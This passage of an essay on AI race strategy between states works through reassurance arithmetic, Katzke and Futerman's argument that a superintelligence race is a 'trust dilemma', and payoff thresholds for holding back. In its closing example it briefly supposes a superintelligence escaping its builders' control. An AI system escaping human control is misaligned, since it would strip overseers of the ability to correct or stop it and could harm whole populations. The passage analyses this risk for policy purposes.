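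None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American superiority and American hostility. Patell and Guest point out that real governments are unlikely to be certain of either. Suppose China sees a 60 per cent chance that AI could produce a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get that advantage, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined chance is about 22 per cent. If reassurance halves the last figure, the combined chance falls to about 11 per cent. With the invented figures in the table above, the threshold for a cyberattack was 20 per cent for a hardened project and 2.5 per cent for an exposed one, so this reassurance would prevent an attack only on the hardened project. Reassurance and protection may therefore work better together, because a rival that finds sabotage easy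 needs far more reassurance before it will hold back.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that would justify a race to superintelligence also give states reasons not to race. A race makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and governments know it, but knowing this gives them reason to attack a project that is about to succeed. A technology that could overpower a nuclear-armed state would also be catastrophic if its owner lost control of it. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people who ran it enormous power over their own country.

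They see only three ways for the leader to avoid the risk of war. Its rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the leader would have no reason to race them. The leader could keep its project secret, but that is difficult at this scale. Or its rivals could believe they might win, which requires a race so close that no one can risk slowing down for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because rivals keep pace with the leader if they can steal its work and have more reason to attack if they can't.

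Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

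The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were worth 9 points instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. A RAND study published in 2026 considers this possible. People who expect a safe and easy victory will therefore disagree with Katzke and Futerman even if they accept the rest of the reasoning.

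Katzke and Futerman also explain why a cautious government might still race. In their example, the United States believes that a superintelligence it built would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. Inspections that cut the 20 per cent chance to below 10 would reverse that decision, even though they would still leave considerable doubt about what China was doing.
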